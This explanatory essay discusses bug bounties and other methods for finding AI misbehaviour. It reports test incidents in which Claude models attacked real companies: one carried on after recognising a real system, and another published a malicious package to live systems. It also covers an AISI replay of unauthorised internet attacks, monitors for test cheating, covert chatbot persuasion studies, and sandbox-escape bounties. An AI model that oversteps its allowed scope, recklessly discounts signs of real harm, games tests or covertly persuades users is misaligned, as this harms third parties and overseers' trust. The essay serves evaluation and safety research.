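In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional company's machines and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that everything was simulated and that it had no internet access. But it did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the test environments.

| Model | Runs | What it did | How it reacted to signs that the target was real |
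|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Broke into a real company that shared its name with the fictional one, and reached a database of real records | Recognised that the system was real in all four runs, but carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems | Considered that this might be a real attack, then talked itself out of the idea |
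| An internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

A bounty would almost certainly have missed these incidents. Outside testers had no access to the runs, and nobody had asked the models to attack real companies. The earliest incident happened in April, but the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing before it contacted them.

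The six runs make up about one in 23,500 of the 141,006, but this isn't a rate of misbehaviour, because the models could reach real targets only through a mistake in the set-up. Four of the six also came from the same test. The newest model behaved best, but three incidents in different situations are far too few to show that newer models are safer, as Anthropic cautions.

Anthropic at first saw the incidents as closer to operational failure than misalignment, because the models had reason to believe that everything was simulated. By September it had disclosed a fourth case. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, it judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. This later judgement seems more accurate, at least for Opus 4.7, which carried on after recognising a real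 system. The incidents also complicate the usual worry about test awareness, since believing that nothing was real made the models more dangerous.

Investigators can learn more about an incident by replaying it with one detail changed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, which makes it harder to blame the whole incident on a mistaken belief about the target. Reading the original transcript could not have settled whether such a belief was to blame.

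Transcript reviews can also miss cheating. The AI Security Institute used an automated monitor to search its own test records for cheating that nobody had requested, and checked the monitor against cases identified by hand. The institute treats the cheating rates it found as lower bounds because the monitor may still miss some attempts.

Developers could offer outsiders a bounty for reading redacted test transcripts and reporting misbehaviour that the developers' own search had missed. The organiser could plant known cases among the transcripts to estimate how many real ones remained unfound. If readers found eight of ten planted cases, they would probably be missing about a fifth of the real ones, provided the real ones were no harder to spot. Most bounties provide no such estimate. Redaction would be the main difficulty, since Anthropic felt able to promise the public only one transcript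 from the July incidents, to protect the organisations affected.

### Harms that build up slowly

A homework chatbot that does slightly too much of every essay might leave pupils worse at writing after a year, even though each reply looks helpful. Detecting this harm requires comparing groups, as with bias that appears only across many outputs, but the groups must also be followed over time.

Many people worry that chatbots could gradually change their users' political opinions. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this with 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. A chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Over eight weeks, this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation.

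No individual tester could have measured either number. People's views on the economy change over eight weeks anyway, as prices and the news change, so researchers need a comparison group to isolate the chatbot's effect. They also need many people to detect a small effect. Suppose two groups of 1,580 each answer one yes-or-no question, and opinion is evenly split. The margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 3.5 points either way, which is too large to detect a 1-point effect reliably. Researchers would need about 40,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. They would need fewer if they questioned the same people before and after, and if they used a finer scale than yes or no.

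A bounty might well have given the wrong impression. A tester could have submitted weeks of logs in which a chatbot quietly worked against its user's opinions, and most judges would surely have found them more disturbing than one open argument. The logs would have been useful proof that a chatbot can behave this way, but they would not have shown that the open argument moved opinion about 21 times as much.

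Covert persuasion could matter even with an effect this small. If 1 point means that one person in a hundred changes sides, a chatbot with the same effect on 50 million users would change the minds of 500,000. The experiment covered only one policy over eight weeks, and the effect could be larger on a subject that users raise every day or know little about.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days. Researchers who question people only immediately after a conversation cannot tell whether the effect lasts.

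A bounty is still useful for testing the protections. Testers can check whether a company that builds a chatbot on a commercial model can instruct it to persuade people secretly, and whether the model's developer notices. They can also report odd patterns they see during long use, which researchers can test in an experiment.

### Bounties on the software around an agent

Developers can limit the damage from a misaligned or hijacked agent by running it in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep its code away from other systems. Sandboxes suit bounties far better than models do, because the tester's code either crosses the boundary or doesn't, reviewers can repeat the escape, and engineers can usually repair the fault. Testers also don't need to know what a model would do unprovoked, because a person can play the hostile agent.

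Vercel (2026), a company that hosts websites and AI agents, ran such a bounty from 18 August to 1 September, paying up to $50,000 per report from a $1 million pool. The company assumed that all code inside the sandbox was hostile. To win, testers had to demonstrate on the live system that they could reach the host computer or another customer's sandbox, or get past the network controls that limit which outside addresses the code can contact.

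Vercel promised to publish what testers broke and how it fixed the faults, and IT Brief New Zealand reported that the company would do so whatever the outcome. No such account seems to have appeared by early December, three months after the bounty closed, so outsiders can't tell whether the sandbox held or how many people seriously attacked it. Before the bounty, Vercel's chief technology officer used an openly downloadable model without safeguards to attack the sandbox. The model didn't escape, but this was a single attempt with a single model.

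In a smaller bounty in April 2026, hackers took less than 48 hours to break Monty, a tool for running code written by AI. According to a summary of Pydantic's *Hack Monty 2*, the developer fixed the flaws, checked the code again and opened a second round with the reward doubled to $10,000.

Even a sandbox that survives a well-run bounty can fail in use. OpenAI's models escaped their test through a previously unknown software flaw, which a bounty might have found first. Anthropic's models could reach the internet because someone had left the connection open. A bounty on the sandbox software could have caught that mistake only if testers had attacked the same configuration that Anthropic used. Developers therefore also need to check every route to the internet before each test and watch the logs while it runs. Anthropic says both precautions would have made the July incidents less likely.
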